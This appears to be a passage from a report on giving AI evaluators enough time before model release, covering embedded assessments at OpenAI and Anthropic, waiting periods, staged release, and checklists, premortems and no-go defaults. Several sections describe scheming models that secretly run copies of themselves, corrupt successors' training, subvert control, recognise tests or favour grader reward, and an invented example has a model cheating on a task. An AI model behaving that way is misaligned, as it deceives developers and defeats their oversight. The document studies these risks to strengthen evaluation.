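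The 20-day figure rests on expert judgment, like Charnock and colleagues' analysis of what testers can do in different amounts of time. No experiment shows that 20 days is enough or that 15 is too few.

### When the clock starts and stops

A 2012 reform gave US drug reviewers about two more months to evaluate most entirely new drugs. The official targets stayed at ten months for a standard drug and six for a priority one, but the FDA changed when it starts counting. Previously it counted from the day an application arrived, and staff spent up to 60 days of the review period checking whether the file was complete enough to review. It now starts counting after those 60 days, so reviewers have about 12 months from the day the file arrives, or eight for a priority drug.

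The FDA can add three months to a review if the company sends major new evidence while it is under way. The European Medicines Agency stops its review clock while a company answers questions, so a slow reply doesn't use up the reviewers' time.

It is still unclear whether the extra time under the reform makes drugs safer. The disputed study of approvals near a deadline covered drugs that companies submitted up to 2006, well before the change. The reform also added scheduled meetings between reviewers and companies, which could improve a review by raising problems earlier. Reviewers still have a deadline, so some of the rush may have moved two months later.

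For AI, the equivalent would be to start counting when testers have a working version of the model and the documents they need, and to pause the count while their access is broken. Changes to the model are harder to handle. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra took 15 weekdays from first access to final report, but SecureBio received updated configurations on the tenth. A clock that restarted with each new version would have counted only six weekdays.

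A full restart would be fairer to the testers but could discourage repairs. If each fix added 20 business days, the developer might prefer to describe a fault in the system card and leave it unfixed. A fixed extension, like the FDA's three months, avoids most of this problem, but someone would still have to decide which changes are major. OpenAI fixed Astra's missing refusals by changing only the safeguards, which might not look like a major change.

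### Publishing the time for interpretation

Even after a long testing period, staff may have little time to interpret the results. STREAM, a 2025 standard for reporting AI evaluations that first covered chemical and biological risks, recommends that developers disclose how much time staff had to do this before release. Such a disclosure would have shown how little time OpenAI's preparedness team had to analyse its results for GPT-4o.

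Disclosure takes little effort and doesn't delay anyone, but it works only indirectly, by making a company reluctant to publish an embarrassingly small number of days. No study has shown that disclosure gives evaluators more time. A company could also satisfy the request with a phrase such as "adequate time", or count the days from the first preliminary score. A more useful disclosure would give the date of the last important result, the date of the decision and who read the evidence in between.

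### Testing throughout training

Evaluators can avoid much of the rush before launch by testing the model during training. UK AISI has proposed starting a new round of tests when a model beats the previous best on general benchmarks, whether during training or after release. It also recommends testing again when the developer makes a significant change, such as adding web search or a longer context window, and when outsiders discover a new way to improve existing models' performance.

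Apollo Research wants outside groups to examine a model's training, which it calls a training-run assessment. The assessors would look at intermediate checkpoints, the model's attempts at training tasks, the rewards it received and the example answers it learned from. They would also check how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo is mainly concerned about scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer. A scheming model could behave well in a final test, but the training records might show when the bad behaviour appeared and what had rewarded it.

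Some evidence suggests that these records hold information a final test would miss. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier joint work with OpenAI in which models increasingly favoured what a grader would reward over users' instructions during reinforcement learning, a form of training. A single test at the end could have found this preference but not shown that it grew during training. Nobody has yet shown that assessing a training run catches a scheming model that would pass ordinary tests.

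Testing more checkpoints also takes more work. A team that tests five checkpoints without extra staff has a fifth of the time for each, and early results may not apply to the model the company releases. Testing during training saves the most time at the end if the team uses the early rounds to build harder tasks and fix its software.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders can't test a model during training unless the developer lets them. An embedded evaluator is employed by an outside organisation but works inside the company for months, with access to its models, records and staff.

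Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the last checkpoint is not enough. First, some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. For example, a misaligned model might run copies of itself without permission or corrupt the training of its successor. Second, many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Third, a model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo adds that no final test could have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

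The argument is strong on the first two points. An outsider given three more weeks with a finished model would still not know whether the company's monitors had covered all internal use of the model. Embedding only partly solves the third problem, since a model may recognise a test whoever runs it, but an embedded evaluator can compare the test results with records of ordinary work.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) bases its design on checking a developer's specific safety claims and publishing the result, as auditors do in other industries. It warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

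The most informative example so far comes from Anthropic, which agreed in October 2026 to independent assessment by METR. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. No outsider could have learned this from testing a finished model, because it concerns how the company works. But much of the evidence was ambiguous, and Anthropic's redactions keep outsiders from checking it.

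### OpenAI's pilot

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the organisations that would take part.

Apollo Research announced that it would send six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them or their successors under control. It planned to test four claims: training did not reward subversion, demanding tests do not bring it out, it has not happened during internal use, and the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

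*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes different jobs for the other three. METR would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, choosing its own priorities within agreed limits. Goodfire would analyse the insides of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz thought looked more like contract work than an independent assessment. Transluce would review OpenAI's own alignment tests.

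The terms give evaluators much more time than a release window, and some freedom to describe what they were denied:

| | Apollo | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Whether models subvert control | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Talking to staff | Freely only with pre-approved employees | Not specified |
| OpenAI's control over the report | May request redaction of confidential information | May request redactions; no published results on internal-only models |
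| What the evaluator may disclose | How redactions and refusals affected its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually frank about the group's position. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI provides the computing power and approves each person Transluce sends. The group wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. It also agreed not to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, the models that most worry Apollo. The OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the unredacted findings, so someone with authority over the company should see them, but the public won't.

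Critics said the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would give a worried employee good reason to keep quiet.

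Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. It may, however, report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet, that assessors could ask to speak to more people and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz thought people should welcome the programme, because nobody had forced OpenAI to do it, but should also be clear that it did not meet the September pledge.

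By early December the dispute was about scope. According to EconoTimes, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. The agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

If Meinke is right, the four months matter less than they seem to. One clear case would disprove the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, but supporting the claim requires records of most of that use. An evaluator who sees only a small part of those records could study them for a year and still not reach a conclusion. Negotiating over access also uses up some of the four months, and Transluce's six weeks include Christmas and New Year.

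### Waiting before a model helps to build the next

In the November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a possible US law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI improving itself, and pacing the development of frontier AI. The speed limit would add a delay at a different point, making a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build its successors.

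Anthropic adopted a wait of 14 days. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Amodei called this an experiment that may grow longer. The wait is shorter than the recommended 60 to 90 days, which The Straits Times attributed to investors and competition. That explanation is plausible, but Amodei argued that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next one.

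The proposal aims to slow development, not to lengthen evaluations. It would give evaluators more time only if they had access during the wait and could extend it when they found a problem. Sixty to 90 days contain about 43 to 64 weekdays, more than twice the EU's 20, while 14 days contain 10.

A waiting period may not slow AI development much. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added one to the AI Futures Project's forecasting model of how quickly AI could speed up its own progress. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect was small because researchers kept working with the best AI model already in use, which was only slightly behind the new one. These figures depend on a single forecasting model of something that has never happened, but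 the reason behind them is sensible.

A company could also weaken the rule by defining its terms narrowly. Anthropic's version covers any model that "advances the frontier" and bars research aimed at improving future models. Staff would have to decide whether a modest improvement advances the frontier, and whether using the model to fix test software counts as that kind of research.

Anthropic made larger changes at the same time. It delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January, and said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its safety and security work by then. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers to detect misuse. Constantin reported that more than 100 staff were moving to safety and security work, in addition to dozens who had already moved, and that the company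 had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Many of those issues may have been trivial, but fixing so many suggests that Anthropic used the time for work it had been putting off.

### Staged release

In a staged release, a company gives a model to a few people first and widens access if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, publishing four versions of increasing size between February and November. The restricted releases of Claude Mythos Preview and of GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities are more recent examples.

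Staged release lets testing continue while some people already benefit. Real use also exposes rare faults that a small team would miss. If a fault appears once in 10,000 conversations, a stage with 30,000 independent conversations has a 95% chance of including it.

Even in a staged release, someone still has to recognise the fault. The users who tried OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update before the full rollout seemed to like it. The way a trusted group uses a model may also be a poor guide to what criminals would do with it. Harm that takes months to develop, such as a user's growing dependence on a chatbot, won't show up in a stage that lasts a week.

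A staged release protects people only if the company has decided what would make it stop and leaves enough time between stages to check for problems. If it fixes the date of every stage in advance, the release can become no safer than an ordinary one. Staging offers little protection for open-weight models, because one person in the first group can copy the weights and pass them on.

### Why a longer window can do harm

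Waiting delays a model's benefits as well as its risks. If the model can find security flaws, defenders go without it while attackers look for the same flaws with other tools. A company that waits alone also loses ground to its rivals. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Charnock and colleagues warned that the model may change during a long testing window. Freezing the model would prevent this, but the developer could not then fix the faults that testers report.

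A model that the public can't use may still be running inside the company, as one of the models in the Hugging Face break-in was. A longer window before public release could raise some risks while lowering others if staff spend two more months using the model with weak monitoring. Starting the window before internal use would avoid this but slow the company's own research, so companies are likely to resist it more.

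Another objection is Parkinson's law, that work expands to fill the time available. Testers with four weeks might start late or polish results that were already clear. The experiments described earlier give this mixed support. People in one submarine simulation collected more information than they needed, but Gonthier's students didn't dawdle when they had no time limit, and they got more puzzles right. A long window probably helps most when testers have a list of further work to do in it.

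### When a delay is worth its cost

A company deciding whether to wait can compare the harm that more testing would prevent with the cost of the delay. Let *p* be the chance that the model has a serious fault, *d* the chance that the extra testing would find the fault in time to fix it, *L* the loss if the company released the model with the fault, and *C* the cost of the delay. Waiting is worthwhile if:

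*p* × *d* × *L* > *C*

Suppose *d* is 0.5, *L* is 500 and *C* is 3, with both losses in millions of dollars. If *p* is 2%, waiting prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.5 × 500 = 5, which is more than 3, so the company should wait. If *p* is 0.5%, waiting prevents an expected loss of only 1.25, so the company should release the model. The two options have equal expected losses when *p* is 3 / (0.5 × 500), or 1.2%.

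The value of waiting also depends heavily on how the testers would use the time. The table shows the expected loss prevented, in millions, when they have a good new test and when they would mostly repeat old ones.

| Chance of a serious fault | New test (*d* = 0.5) | Old tests again (*d* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 1% | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 2% | 5 | 1 |
| 5% | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 25 | 5 |

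With only old tests to repeat, waiting isn't worth 3 million until the chance of a fault reaches 6%.

The same calculation can show when to stop. If *p* starts at 2% and the extra testing finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls to:

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*) = 0.01 / 0.99 = 1.01%

A second delay of the same length would then prevent a loss of about 2.5, even if the testers could think of another test as good as the first. That is less than 3, so the company should wait once and then release.

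All of this depends on *p*, which a rushed team can only guess. Few people can tell a 2% chance from a 0.5% chance by intuition, yet the answer changes between them. Records from earlier releases don't help much, because a company would need about 250 comparable models without a serious fault to be reasonably sure that fewer than 1.2% of models have one, and no company has released anything like that many.

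Guessing *p* too low can cost more than guessing it too high. If the team guesses too high, it loses at most the 3 million cost of an unnecessary delay. If it guesses 0.5% when the real chance is 10%, it skips a delay that would have cost 3 million and prevented an expected loss of 25 million, for a net expected loss of 22 million. This favours waiting when the guess is poor, but a company that always followed this argument would never release anything.

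Haste can also make the guess for *p* too low. A team that has found nothing after trying one scaffold and a few familiar attacks is likely to underestimate *p* and then conclude that it doesn't need the extra time, even though the model looked safe because the search was short.

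## Procedures that protect judgment in the time available

A team that can't change the launch date can still change how it uses the time it has. Checklists and structured questions can help a tester remember a step or question a first conclusion, and rules about authority can keep a group from treating the launch as already decided. Nearly all the evidence comes from hospitals, laboratories and spaceflight, and no one appears to have run a controlled test of these procedures with AI evaluators.

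### Checklists

People under stress have more trouble paying attention and recalling what they know, so a written list of steps may help them most in an emergency. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* makes this argument and summarises the best-known test of it, a 2013 trial by Arriaga and colleagues. Seventeen operating-room teams handled 106 simulated crises, such as cardiac arrest or massive bleeding. Each team had a checklist for a randomly chosen half of its crises and worked from memory in the rest. Teams missed 6% of lifesaving steps with the checklists and 23% without them.

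Every team did better with the checklists, which is good evidence that checklists help skilled people under time pressure. But these checklists had been written for the crises the teams faced, and nobody writing one for AI evaluations can be as sure what will go wrong.

Other trials found smaller benefits. In *Simulation-based randomized trial of medical emergency cognitive aids*, 80 teams of trainee doctors managed 240 simulated emergencies. Written aids reduced missed steps by only nine percentage points, and teams used the wrong aid in 4% of cases. Dryver, Knutsson and colleagues (2021), in *Impediments to and impact of checklists on performance of emergency interventions*, ran 100 simulations with 347 staff at Swedish primary care centres. Checklists on the walls and the emergency cart sped up one of ten treatments and had no effect on whether teams gave the treatments. Staff often struggled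 with the physical task, using the adrenaline injector wrongly on 28 of 37 occasions, and some held it upside down. Similarly, a checklist line such as "read the failed runs" doesn't help a tester who doesn't know where the transcripts are.

Surgeons use checklists in routine operations too, with widely varying results. The World Health Organization's 19-item list became famous after a 2009 study found large improvements. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) tested the list by introducing it to five surgical specialties at two hospitals in random order. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals before and after they adopted checklists.

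| Study | Complications, before and after | Deaths, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Original WHO study | 11.0%, 7.0% | 1.5%, 0.8% |
| Haugen and colleagues | 19.9%, 11.5% | 1.6%, 1.0% (not significant) |
| Urbach and colleagues | 3.86%, 3.82% (not significant) | 0.71%, 0.65% (not significant) |

Ontario's result doesn't rule out a benefit. About 61% of its operations were outpatient procedures, and the confidence interval for the odds of death ranged from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. Hospitals may also have used the checklist less than they claimed. Ontario publishes each hospital's compliance rate, and almost all the large community hospitals reported 99% or 100%. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety expert at Harvard, didn't believe such figures, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*.

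A compliance rate can mislead if it counts forms that are only partly filled in. For *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates*, Bekos, Bodner-Adler and colleagues (2022) checked the records of 103 operations in Vienna. The checklist was in 93% of the files, but staff had ticked every item on only 22% of the forms. Bekos and colleagues also cite a study by van Klei and colleagues that found patients were less likely to die when staff had completed the checklist, but not when they had left it incomplete. This doesn't prove that the checklist prevented deaths, because staff may leave it unfinished when an operation is going badly.

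If an AI company published the share of evaluations with a completed checklist, testers could easily end up ticking boxes without doing the checks. A short list of steps that hurried testers skip would be more useful: confirming which checkpoint is running, checking that the tools work, and reading some failed runs for signs of broken software and some successful ones for signs of cheating. The list would still only remind testers of faults that somebody had already thought of.

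### Imagining that the release has failed

In a premortem, a leader tells the team to imagine that its plan has failed badly. Everyone privately writes down reasons for the failure, then members take turns reading one out. The psychologist Gary Klein designed the exercise to counter overconfidence and the reluctance to criticise a plan that colleagues support. McDermott (2023) describes Klein demonstrating that reluctance at a 2022 workshop by asking the audience for comments on the agenda. Nobody spoke, although McDermott had noticed that the order of events was odd.

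Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) found that people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined it had certainly happened than when they imagined it might. The researchers didn't assess whether the reasons were any good. Supporters of premortems often claim that the technique makes people 30% better at identifying the correct reasons for an outcome, which Collins, in *The premortem*, traces to a misreading of this study.

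In an experiment by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), 178 students evaluated a plan for a flu lockdown. A premortem, in which students imagined that the plan had failed, lowered their confidence in it about twice as much as listing either its drawbacks or both its advantages and drawbacks. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) also found a large drop in confidence among 53 students. But imagining failure would probably lower confidence in a good plan too, so neither result shows that the students judged the plan more accurately.

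Two other experiments measured the quality of the work more directly. Gallop and Bischoff (2016) gave teams drawn from 101 experienced managers and engineers 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to modify a torpedo. Expert judges assessed the results independently and found that teams using a premortem identified more risks that were both original and plausible than teams that brainstormed. In *Premortem light* (2016), 48 US officer cadets attempted six field challenges in small teams, using a short premortem for half of the challenges. They made fewer errors with the premortem and took no longer overall.

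Premortems can also give people excuses. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports four studies with 2,345 people who were making sports predictions, setting health goals or solving anagrams. Premortems reduced their confidence but led them to blame imagined failures more on things they couldn't control, such as luck. People who did premortems were no more likely than the other participants to do anything to improve their results. An AI team could write "a very skilled attacker found a way in" and carry on as before. It might avoid this by listing a test it could run for each reason, though none of these studies tried that.

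The timing of a pre-mortem probably matters as well. Alliance for Decision Education's *Conducting a pre mortem* advises teams to begin early, because people facing a deadline tend to avoid hard truths. This is practical advice, not an experimental finding, but it makes sense, because a team that realises on the first day that nobody plans to test image inputs can still arrange those tests.

### Arguing against a first conclusion

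Testers can also check a conclusion by asking whether they would have judged the evidence the same way if it had supported the opposite conclusion. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tried this with students who held strong views on the death penalty and had read two studies with opposite results. Students told to be objective still judged the study they agreed with more favourably. Having students ask this question about each study largely removed the bias.

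In its staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic accepted 11 reassuring answers and apparently followed up only the worrying ones. It might have helped to ask the same question there, namely whether Anthropic would have accepted 11 worrying answers without following them up.

Considering the opposite can also weaken anchoring. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) had German car experts value a used car after hearing someone else's high or low estimate. Asking them why that estimate might be wrong reduced its influence by about two-thirds. But Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) found that people who struggled to think of ten ways an event could have turned out differently became more convinced that the actual outcome had been inevitable. A hurried tester should probably look for only two or three other explanations for a low score.

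### Deciding in advance what a result will mean

A team that sets its threshold before testing can't quietly choose a more convenient one afterwards. It also needs a stopping rule, which fixes how many attempts to make and what would justify more. Suppose a model fails a safety check in half its runs. If the team runs the check up to three times and stops at the first pass, the model has a 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% chance of passing. Even an honest tester, when tired, can easily find a reason to distrust a bad result and rerun the test.

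Medical research offers the best evidence that such rules matter. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at large US government-funded trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main measure. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register that measure in advance, only two (8%) did. Other things also changed, including ordinary care, so advance registration may explain only part of the drop.

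A threshold helps little once the test behind it becomes too easy. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 scored about 100% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and that the company's existing tests could no longer track progress in hacking. Its scaling policy had no formal threshold for hacking, so it had no written rule for what to do next.

For automated research, Anthropic had decided on a response in advance. When it released Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model with greater abilities, so that its compliance wouldn't depend on a difficult and subjective judgment of what the model could do. The tests of Opus 4.6 were inconclusive, but the promise still applied. Someone still has to decide which models count as "frontier". Anthropic left that word out when it first described the promise in the Opus 4.6 system card, and restored it five days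 after release.

People can also ignore a clear threshold, as airline crews usually do when the rules tell them to abandon a landing. A company could count its exceptions and review the threshold when they become common. If the threshold is unrealistic, openly changing it is better than continuing to ignore it.

### Independent estimates before discussion

The first person to speak in a meeting can anchor everyone else's judgment. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) measured this kind of influence by having 144 students answer factual questions several times. Some could see other people's answers between rounds. Those students' answers became more alike without the group becoming more accurate, and the students grew more confident.

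Discussion isn't always harmful. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) found that groups became more accurate when people exchanged estimates in a network where everyone had similar influence. If team members write down their estimates before a discussion, they can still see afterward where they initially disagreed.

Suppose four testers privately put the chance that a model is dangerous at 1% and a fifth puts it at 40%. Asking the fifth tester why is more useful than taking the median (1%) or the average (8.8%). If the head of the team had spoken first and said "about 1%", the fifth tester might never have shared the higher figure.

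Separate answers also add little if everyone relied on the same summary. Using the correction applied earlier to similar attacks, 16 people whose errors correlate at 0.5 provide about as much information as two independent people. A team can reduce this correlation by giving people different transcripts to read before they make their estimates.

### Practising with a deadline

Training may prevent some of the stress. Saunders, Driskell and colleagues (1996) combined 37 studies of stress inoculation training, in which people learn ways of coping and then practise them under increasing pressure. The training was clearly linked to lower anxiety and moderately linked to better performance under stress (a correlation of about 0.3). Many of the studies dealt with fears of things like public speaking, which have little in common with interpreting a benchmark.

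Practice also makes people familiar with their equipment. In the Swedish simulations, teams took a median of 186 seconds to give oxygen in the first scenario and 96 in the second, after feedback and a chance to handle the equipment. Differences between the scenarios may explain some of the improvement, but an evaluation team would still benefit from discovering a broken login or missing log file in a rehearsal.

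OpenAI's team rehearsed before its one-week test of GPT-4o but still had little time to interpret the results. A more realistic exercise would give testers an old model with a planted fault and a misleading score, then require them to write a conclusion by the end of the day. If trainers reward only speed, though, testers may learn to skip checks.

### Who has the authority to stop

None of these methods helps much if the managers running a project can waive its safety limits, as Mulloy did with the shuttle's O-rings. After the second shuttle disaster, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an engineering authority funded directly by NASA headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would set the technical requirements, and nobody else could waive them.

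A disagreement soon tested the arrangements NASA had adopted. In June 2006, the agency's chief engineer and its head of safety recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because of the risk from foam on its fuel tank. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew safely, which doesn't prove that Griffin was right. But the objection reached the top of the agency, unlike the Thiokol engineers' objections before the Challenger launch.

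Anthropic's Alignment Stress Testing team has a similar role but less power. Its criticism of the Opus 4.6 capability report went directly to the decision-makers, but the team could only advise them, and its members worked for the company that wanted to launch. METR later disputed the count in the staff survey, so the internal review left at least one checkable question unsettled.

Reviewers also need time to read. The Opus 4.6 system card is more than 200 pages long, and reading it at three minutes a page would take over ten hours. A reviewer who received a report of that length the evening before a decision could sign off on it, but couldn't have checked much of it. A company could prevent this by making the decision date depend on when reviewers receive the report. If the date can't move, the company should send reviewers each part as testers finish it.

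### Making "no" the default

Under a default of no-go, a release can't proceed if required evidence is missing. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to launch, whereas Thiokol's engineers were expected to prove that launching was unsafe. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) combined 58 studies of defaults and found that people were considerably more likely to choose an option when it was the default. Most of those studies were about choices such as enrolling in a scheme or buying a product, so they are weak evidence of how defaults affect executives who badly want to launch.

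A long list of requirements can make waivers routine. If a company requires 20 pieces of evidence, and each has an independent 5% chance of being missing on the day, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With five pieces, it is 23%. The longer list would block most launches, and managers would soon get used to waiving it. A company should therefore require only evidence that it would delay a launch to obtain, and should have someone outside the launch team sign any waiver.

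### Protecting people who object

Even one ally can make it much easier to disagree. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people judged the lengths of lines after hearing a group of actors give an obviously wrong answer. They went along with the group about a quarter as often when one other person answered correctly. But at Thiokol, four managers made the decision without Roger Boisjoly or his ally. Procedures that protect dissent therefore achieve little unless they also require the person deciding to respond to it.

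Some groups appoint a devil's advocate to argue the other side. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found that people who really disagreed prompted more original thinking than people playing the role, perhaps because everyone knows that a devil's advocate doesn't mean it. A private vote before the meeting may be a better way to find the real objectors.

Formal channels for reporting risks can be too slow to affect a launch. A 2025 California law requires large AI developers to let certain staff report catastrophic risks anonymously within the company, and to give them monthly updates on the company's response. In a ten-day evaluation, the first update might arrive after the model is public. An urgent objection and the evidence for it need to reach the people making the decision before they meet.

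### Which procedures have the best evidence

The table ranks the procedures by how directly researchers have tested them, with the most directly tested first. A low rank means that the evidence is weak, but the effect may still be large. Some procedures are hard to test directly because researchers can't, for example, randomly assign space agencies to have an independent engineering authority.

| Procedure | Best evidence | Main weakness of the evidence |
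|---|---|---|
| Checklists | Randomised trials with professionals in simulated crises | Mixed results in routine use |
| Practice under pressure | Combined results of 37 studies | Mostly about anxiety, not complex judgment |
| Thresholds and stopping rules | Heart-disease trials before and after advance registration | Other changes over the same years |
| Considering the opposite | Laboratory experiments | Little testing under deadlines |
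| Premortem | Small experiments with engineers and cadets | Larger studies mainly measured confidence |
| Independent estimates | Laboratory experiments | Discussion sometimes improves accuracy |
| Default of no-go | Studies of consumer and personal choices | No test on release decisions |
| Protected dissent | Conformity experiments and accident inquiries | No test of a reporting channel |
| Independent authority or critique team | Accident inquiries | No comparison with organisations that lack one |

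### An illustration: ten working days

This example is invented, and nobody has tested the schedule as a whole. Four evaluators have ten working days to judge whether a new model could help someone break into a company's network. They plan 30 batches of tests and can run five a day.

| Day | Work |
|---|---|
| 1 | Set thresholds and stopping rules, hold a 45-minute premortem, list what they will not test |
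| 2–5 | Run the first 20 batches |
| 6–7 | Run the last 10 while an outside reader examines the first 20 |
| 8 | Repeat failed batches |
| 9 | Write separate estimates, then a draft report; send it to a critic |
| 10 | Answer the critic and deliver the report |

The team writes its list of untested risks on the first day because the gaps are easier to admit then. By the tenth day, a tester may be reluctant to mention that nobody tried attacks in other languages. Listing the gaps early also gives the developer nine days to fill one or send someone who can.

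An outside reader reviews the runs without knowing the launch date or the team's conclusions. Reading 20 successful runs and 20 failed ones at six minutes each takes four hours. If the reader finds that a missing tool caused some of the failures, the team can still fix the problem. Keeping the date secret may be impossible inside a company where staff already know it, so the reader might have to come from another organisation.

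The eighth day is reserved for rerunning batches that fail because of software faults. If each of the 30 batches has an independent 10% chance of failing, the team should expect three failures. There is a 35% chance that time for three repeats would be too little, but only a 7% chance that time for five would be. If a single fault can spoil many batches, even a full day may not be enough.

The final report sorts its findings into three categories. A finding is "tested and clear" if the results answered the question by the standard set on the first day, whether or not the answer was reassuring.

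| Question | Category | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model refuse direct requests for attack code? | Tested and clear | It refused all 300 varied requests |
| Can it break into a defended network? | Tested and unclear | It solved 2 of 10 tasks but cheated on one; broken tools spoiled three others |
| Does it refuse requests hidden in images? | Not tested | Already on the first day's list |
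| Do the final safeguards work? | Not tested | The developer changed them on day 9 |

An executive who reads only this table can't mistake the last two rows for good news. If the company requires a test of the final safeguards before release, it holds the model back by default until the test is done. Anyone who wants to launch on the planned date without the test must ask someone outside the launch team to sign a waiver saying that nobody has tested the final safeguards.
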